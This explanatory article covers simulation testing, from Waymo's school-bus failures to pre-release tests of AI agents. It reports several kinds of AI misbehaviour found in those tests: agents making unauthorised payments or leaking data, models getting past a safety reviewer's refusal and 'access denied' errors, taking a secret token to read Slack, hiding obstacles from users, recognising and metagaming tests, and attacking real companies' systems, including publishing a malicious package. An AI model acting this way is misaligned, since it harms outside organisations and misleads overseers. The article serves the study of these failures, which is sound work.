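Two features that are each sensible alone combined to make some of Waymo's cars behave dangerously around school buses. An older feature keeps the cars from obstructing buses, and a software release in August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

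Waymo installed a software correction between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which doesn't explain how the correction was validated. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of the cars may still have been running the old software at the time.

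The November correction had changed the software's priorities, but a later violation came from a person's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulator in which remote staff always answer correctly could not have produced this violation.

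In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how outsiders can trust a company's claim that it has solved a problem. Waymo could help by publishing how often its cars meet stopped school buses and how often they pass them illegally.

### Which remedies help with which omissions

Engineers have several ways to prepare for conditions they did not simulate. Most of these methods work well for some omissions and poorly for others.

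| Remedy | Known condition left out | Known part behaving in an unknown way | Interaction nobody considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rare events | Strong | Weak | Works only if the simulator includes the link between the parts |
| Random fault injection | Weak | Strong | Works only if the simulator includes the link between the parts |
| Wide safety margins | Help if the condition uses up a margin | Help if the fault uses up a margin | Help if the interaction uses up a margin |
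| Onboard checks of the operating domain | Strong if sensors can measure the condition | Catch some faults | Weak |
| Gradual release | Finds common conditions | Finds common faults | Misses interactions that need a large fleet |
| Adding incidents to the simulator | Works after the first incident | Works after the first incident | Works after the first incident, if the simulator includes the link |

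Generated events are most useful for conditions that engineers know about but have rarely recorded. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that, on 20 April 2026, came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not safely cross, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. A world model could generate many such floods for testing. It could also generate a thousand scenarios with dark traffic signals, but none would create a backlog of requests if the simulator contained only one robotaxi.

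In random fault injection, the simulator introduces faults at random moments, such as a frozen sensor reading, a delayed message or a reversed answer from a remote worker. Engineers only need to know how a fault would affect the rest of the system, not why it would occur. For example, late rangefinder readings have the same effect on landing software whether the cause is age, damage or poor design. If the simulator gave wrong answers to 1% of the cars' questions, it could reproduce what happened in Austin even if engineers didn't know why the person made a mistake.

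Fault injection can reveal an interaction only if the simulator contains the links involved. If every simulated brake has its own channel, engineers can stall a motor repeatedly without producing a hard-brake. The blackout and the brake faults both involved a shared resource, so it makes sense to start with anything that several parts or vehicles share. For a robotaxi company, that includes the remote staff, the mobile network and the road. Engineers can simulate each one when it is slow, overloaded or unavailable.

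Safety margins can help even when nobody has guessed the cause of a problem. Doubling the remote staff in the blackout example would cut the stops for 1,000 cars from 30 minutes to 5, whatever caused their requests for help. But margins can also slow a system down. If Perseverance had kept up its usual AutoNav average during its 35 short drives, it would have covered about 4.5 kilometres instead of 1.5. The strict limits may account for only part of that difference, because the rough ground might have slowed the rover with any settings. A margin also protects only one quantity, so more clearance under the rover would not have helped its brakes.

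An onboard check compares current conditions with the operating domain. When the team let AutoNav plan for tilts of up to 24 degrees, they kept a separate limit of 25 degrees for the rover's actual tilt. The rover uses its accelerometers to check its tilt against this limit eight times a second, so it can stop even if AutoNav has misjudged the slope. According to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps after the flood while it worked on a permanent remedy.

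These checks can fail along with the system they are meant to protect. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, a rule against driving in construction zones won't stop it. The blackout was even harder to detect, because each car faced a dark signal of a kind it could handle, and only the number of cars asking for help was unusual. When a check does find a problem, a rover can stop and wait, but a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as able to manage without human help.

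Gradual release limits the harm from conditions the simulator left out. Waymo expands its service in stages, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But small trials can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once per 100,000 car-days of driving, a trial with 100 cars for 30 days has only a 3% chance of finding it. A fleet of 4,000 cars would encounter it every 25 days on average.

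A small trial can also miss a problem that depends on fleet size. In the blackout example, 100 cars get answers as quickly as one car does, so the company would have to recheck the capacity of its remote staff each time the fleet grew, preferably in a simulation of the larger fleet.

Engineers can correct every kind of omission by adding incidents to the simulator, but only after something has gone wrong. How well this works also depends on how much of the incident they reproduce. A recording from one robotaxi in the blackout would include its long wait for an answer, so engineers could use it to test whether the car waits in a safer place. To test whether the backlog would happen again, they would have to add the other cars and the people answering them.

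## Simulated workplaces for AI agents

People, files, inboxes and payment systems make up much of the simulated world for an AI agent that does office work, whereas people who answer questions are a small part of most driving simulators.

Such an agent combines a language model, a neural network that generates text, with a program called a harness that turns some of that text into actions. For example, if the model writes a request to search an inbox, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. This forms a closed loop like Ingenuity's. Before releasing an agent, developers can run the real model and harness in a simulated workplace to see whether the agent does its work and what harm it causes.

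### One run, from task to score

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an agent will make payments without permission. The agent's task is to pay an overdue invoice for £1,400.

1. Starting state: a program fills a simulated inbox and payment system with invented data. Two suppliers have almost the same name, and the company's rules say that a manager must approve payments above £1,000.
2. Instructions: the harness gives the model its standing instructions, a list of tools and the task.
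3. Action: the model asks to search the inbox. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns two invoices. The model then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats.
4. Colleagues: if the agent asks for approval, a second language model plays the manager and replies, using facts that the developer has written.
5. Outcome: when the agent reports that it has finished, a program checks the payment system. The agent fails if it paid the wrong supplier or paid without approval.
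6. Transcript: another model goes through the full record of the run for faults that leave no trace in the payment system, such as a false claim to have checked the invoice.

The agent can pass by asking the manager, so the test doesn't force it to choose between failing the task and breaking a rule. A language model's output varies from run to run, so developers repeat the test. If 3 of 100 runs end in an unauthorised payment, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%.

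### What counts as the deployed software

An agent's deployed software consists of its model, standing instructions, tools and permissions. If a test changes any of these, its results may not apply to the released agent.

Models change a lot during training. Anthropic scored its models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence on a scale from 1 to 10 (worst). Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 late in it, so a test of the early version would have made the released model look much worse than it was. Permissions also matter, because a test can't show whether an agent would make unauthorised payments if its test account can't make payments at all.

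OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how instructions affect agents' safety. OpenAI tested its models in realistic versions of email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. It made the tasks tricky with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. The table shows the share of runs with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak.

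| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Users get the policy by default, so the second row is closer to real use. Without the policy, Astra had 82% fewer harmful outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol, but with it the reduction was about 62%. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave a figure of 89% for a test it described in similar terms.

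OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two other tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Checking the final files or payments would not catch these omissions, because they occur only in what the agent tells the user. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

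Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad sign. Mowshowitz argues that alignment gets harder and the tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean that developers are falling behind.

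### Hand-built and imitated tools

Developers can build working copies of the tools by hand, as OpenAI did for its workplace tests, so that they can put an agent in exactly the situation they want to study. One of these tests starts just after a second model, which reviews risky commands, has refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on it.

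But a small change in the situation can produce a very different result. When the obstacle was a warning from the simulated workplace, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A model's good behavior in one hand-built test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another. These percentages also don't show how often models do this in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose situations that were likely to cause trouble.

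Copying every program in a company by hand would take far too long, and letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Instead, another language model can imitate the programs by writing the output that each would have returned. These outputs must be consistent with what the agent has already done. If the agent deletes a file and lists the folder's contents ten steps later, the file must still be gone.

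Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with records of employees using Codex. They gave the imitating model four aids:

- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool replies
- read-only access to network services.

Another language model then compared the real run with the simulated one and had to identify the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A perfect imitation would score 50%, but so would a poor one if the judge could only guess. Williams and colleagues had spent eight rounds improving the imitation and the judge against each other, so a different judge might find signs of simulation that this one missed.

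### Forecasts from real conversations

Replay starts from what real users asked. OpenAI had built tests from production conversations in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed the idea into a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, from users who let OpenAI use their data, and remove identifying details.
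2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use language models to count replies in 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools.
5. After release, count the same categories in real conversations and compare.

This is close to log replay in a driving simulator, because the recorded user can't react to the new reply. Stopping after one reply keeps the new conversation from drifting far from the recorded one. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but a single reply can't reveal harm that builds up over a long exchange.

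Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was in the right direction 84% of the time. For 13 of these changes, OpenAI could also make a prediction from its usual tests of difficult prompts. Replay was correct for 12 of them, and the usual tests were correct for seven.

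The forecast rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate overall. Replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, although developers can't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

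The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real one, and much less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

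A sample of old conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest a method like importance sampling, but that would still miss a failure that depends on a new tool, since no old conversation includes that tool.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

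OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by combining replay with imitated tools. It ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials such as passwords.

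### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Evaluation awareness can also make a new model look safer than the old one even when it is no safer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks it treats as real and 0.2% of tasks it treats as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, developers will measure a rate of 1.1%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.38%, although both versions behave the same in real use.

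Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests |
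|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | Nearly 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The separate copy usually recognised tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Questioning a copy measures what the model can detect when asked, which may be more than it considers during a task. Searching the model's reasoning can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

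By all three measures, replayed conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did, but that advantage may be shrinking for agents. In the Codex replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Written awareness therefore can't explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness could explain some of it.

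The rate depends heavily on the test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Training can also increase evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests of OpenAI models, reports that it rose from 2% in an early version of one model to 20.6% in a late version from the same training run.

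### Real systems taken for simulated ones

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet.

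The instructions also didn't say which systems the models could attack. In two of the incidents the practice system had become unreachable, so the models could not finish the exercise as intended. The four models treated the outside systems differently:

| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | Why the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
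| Internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | The system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It reached its limit on text |

Only the first two models mistook the real internet for a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, partly because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

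Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said then that they were closer to operational failures and that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

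The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

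Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, stronger signs of a real system increased the share of runs in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real, from about 11% to 88%. The model was still about as likely to go ahead. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package there, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

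Training may partly explain this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so the assumption that an environment is simulated has usually been correct. If 999 out of 1,000 environments are simulated, evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one leaves only a 9% chance that the current one is real.

But that doesn't justify an attack. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about one of its steps, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1–2%. Even that risk is too high when a mistake would harm a real organisation and the only gain is finishing an exercise.

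Anthropic called the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

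### Realism, isolation and instructions

Anthropic has since built such an exercise, with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so the test can't establish how often these models would do the same to a real system.

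More realistic tests would reduce this uncertainty. Ivanov, who has built alignment tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, argues that it is acceptable if models then suspect that real use is a test too. That is reasonable for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to cause harm. For such a model, realistic tests could worsen the confusion between tests and real use.

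Isolation works whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A simple precaution would be to try to reach an outside address from within the test before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

Isolation can still fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Some tests also need a live connection. In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

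Developers could also instruct agents to act as if all consequences were real. Anthropic tested related instructions, though not that exact one. When it reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns, but it stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A single instruction at the start of a run of hundreds of steps may therefore have little effect.

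Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than adding proof that the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns and 67% of reruns with the added proof. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and the remaining actions were mostly reading data. It fell to zero when a direct message forbade access.

Letting a model give up on an impossible exercise also helps. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an exercise without penalty if a fault made the exercise impossible. In reruns that started from the point where its practice system had shut down, the model gave up within four steps every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command didn't work.

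These results support telling an agent which systems it may touch, repeating these limits during the run and giving it a working way to stop. A general instruction to treat everything as real could make a security exercise useless, because the agent might refuse to attack the practice system.

Training can teach the same caution. Anthropic makes some simulated tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts this and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In an experiment that started from a half-trained version of Mythos 5, adding more of these tasks lowered the model's average score for explaining away evidence from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1.

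Anthropic had an early set of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and the two versions differed only slightly on the alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.
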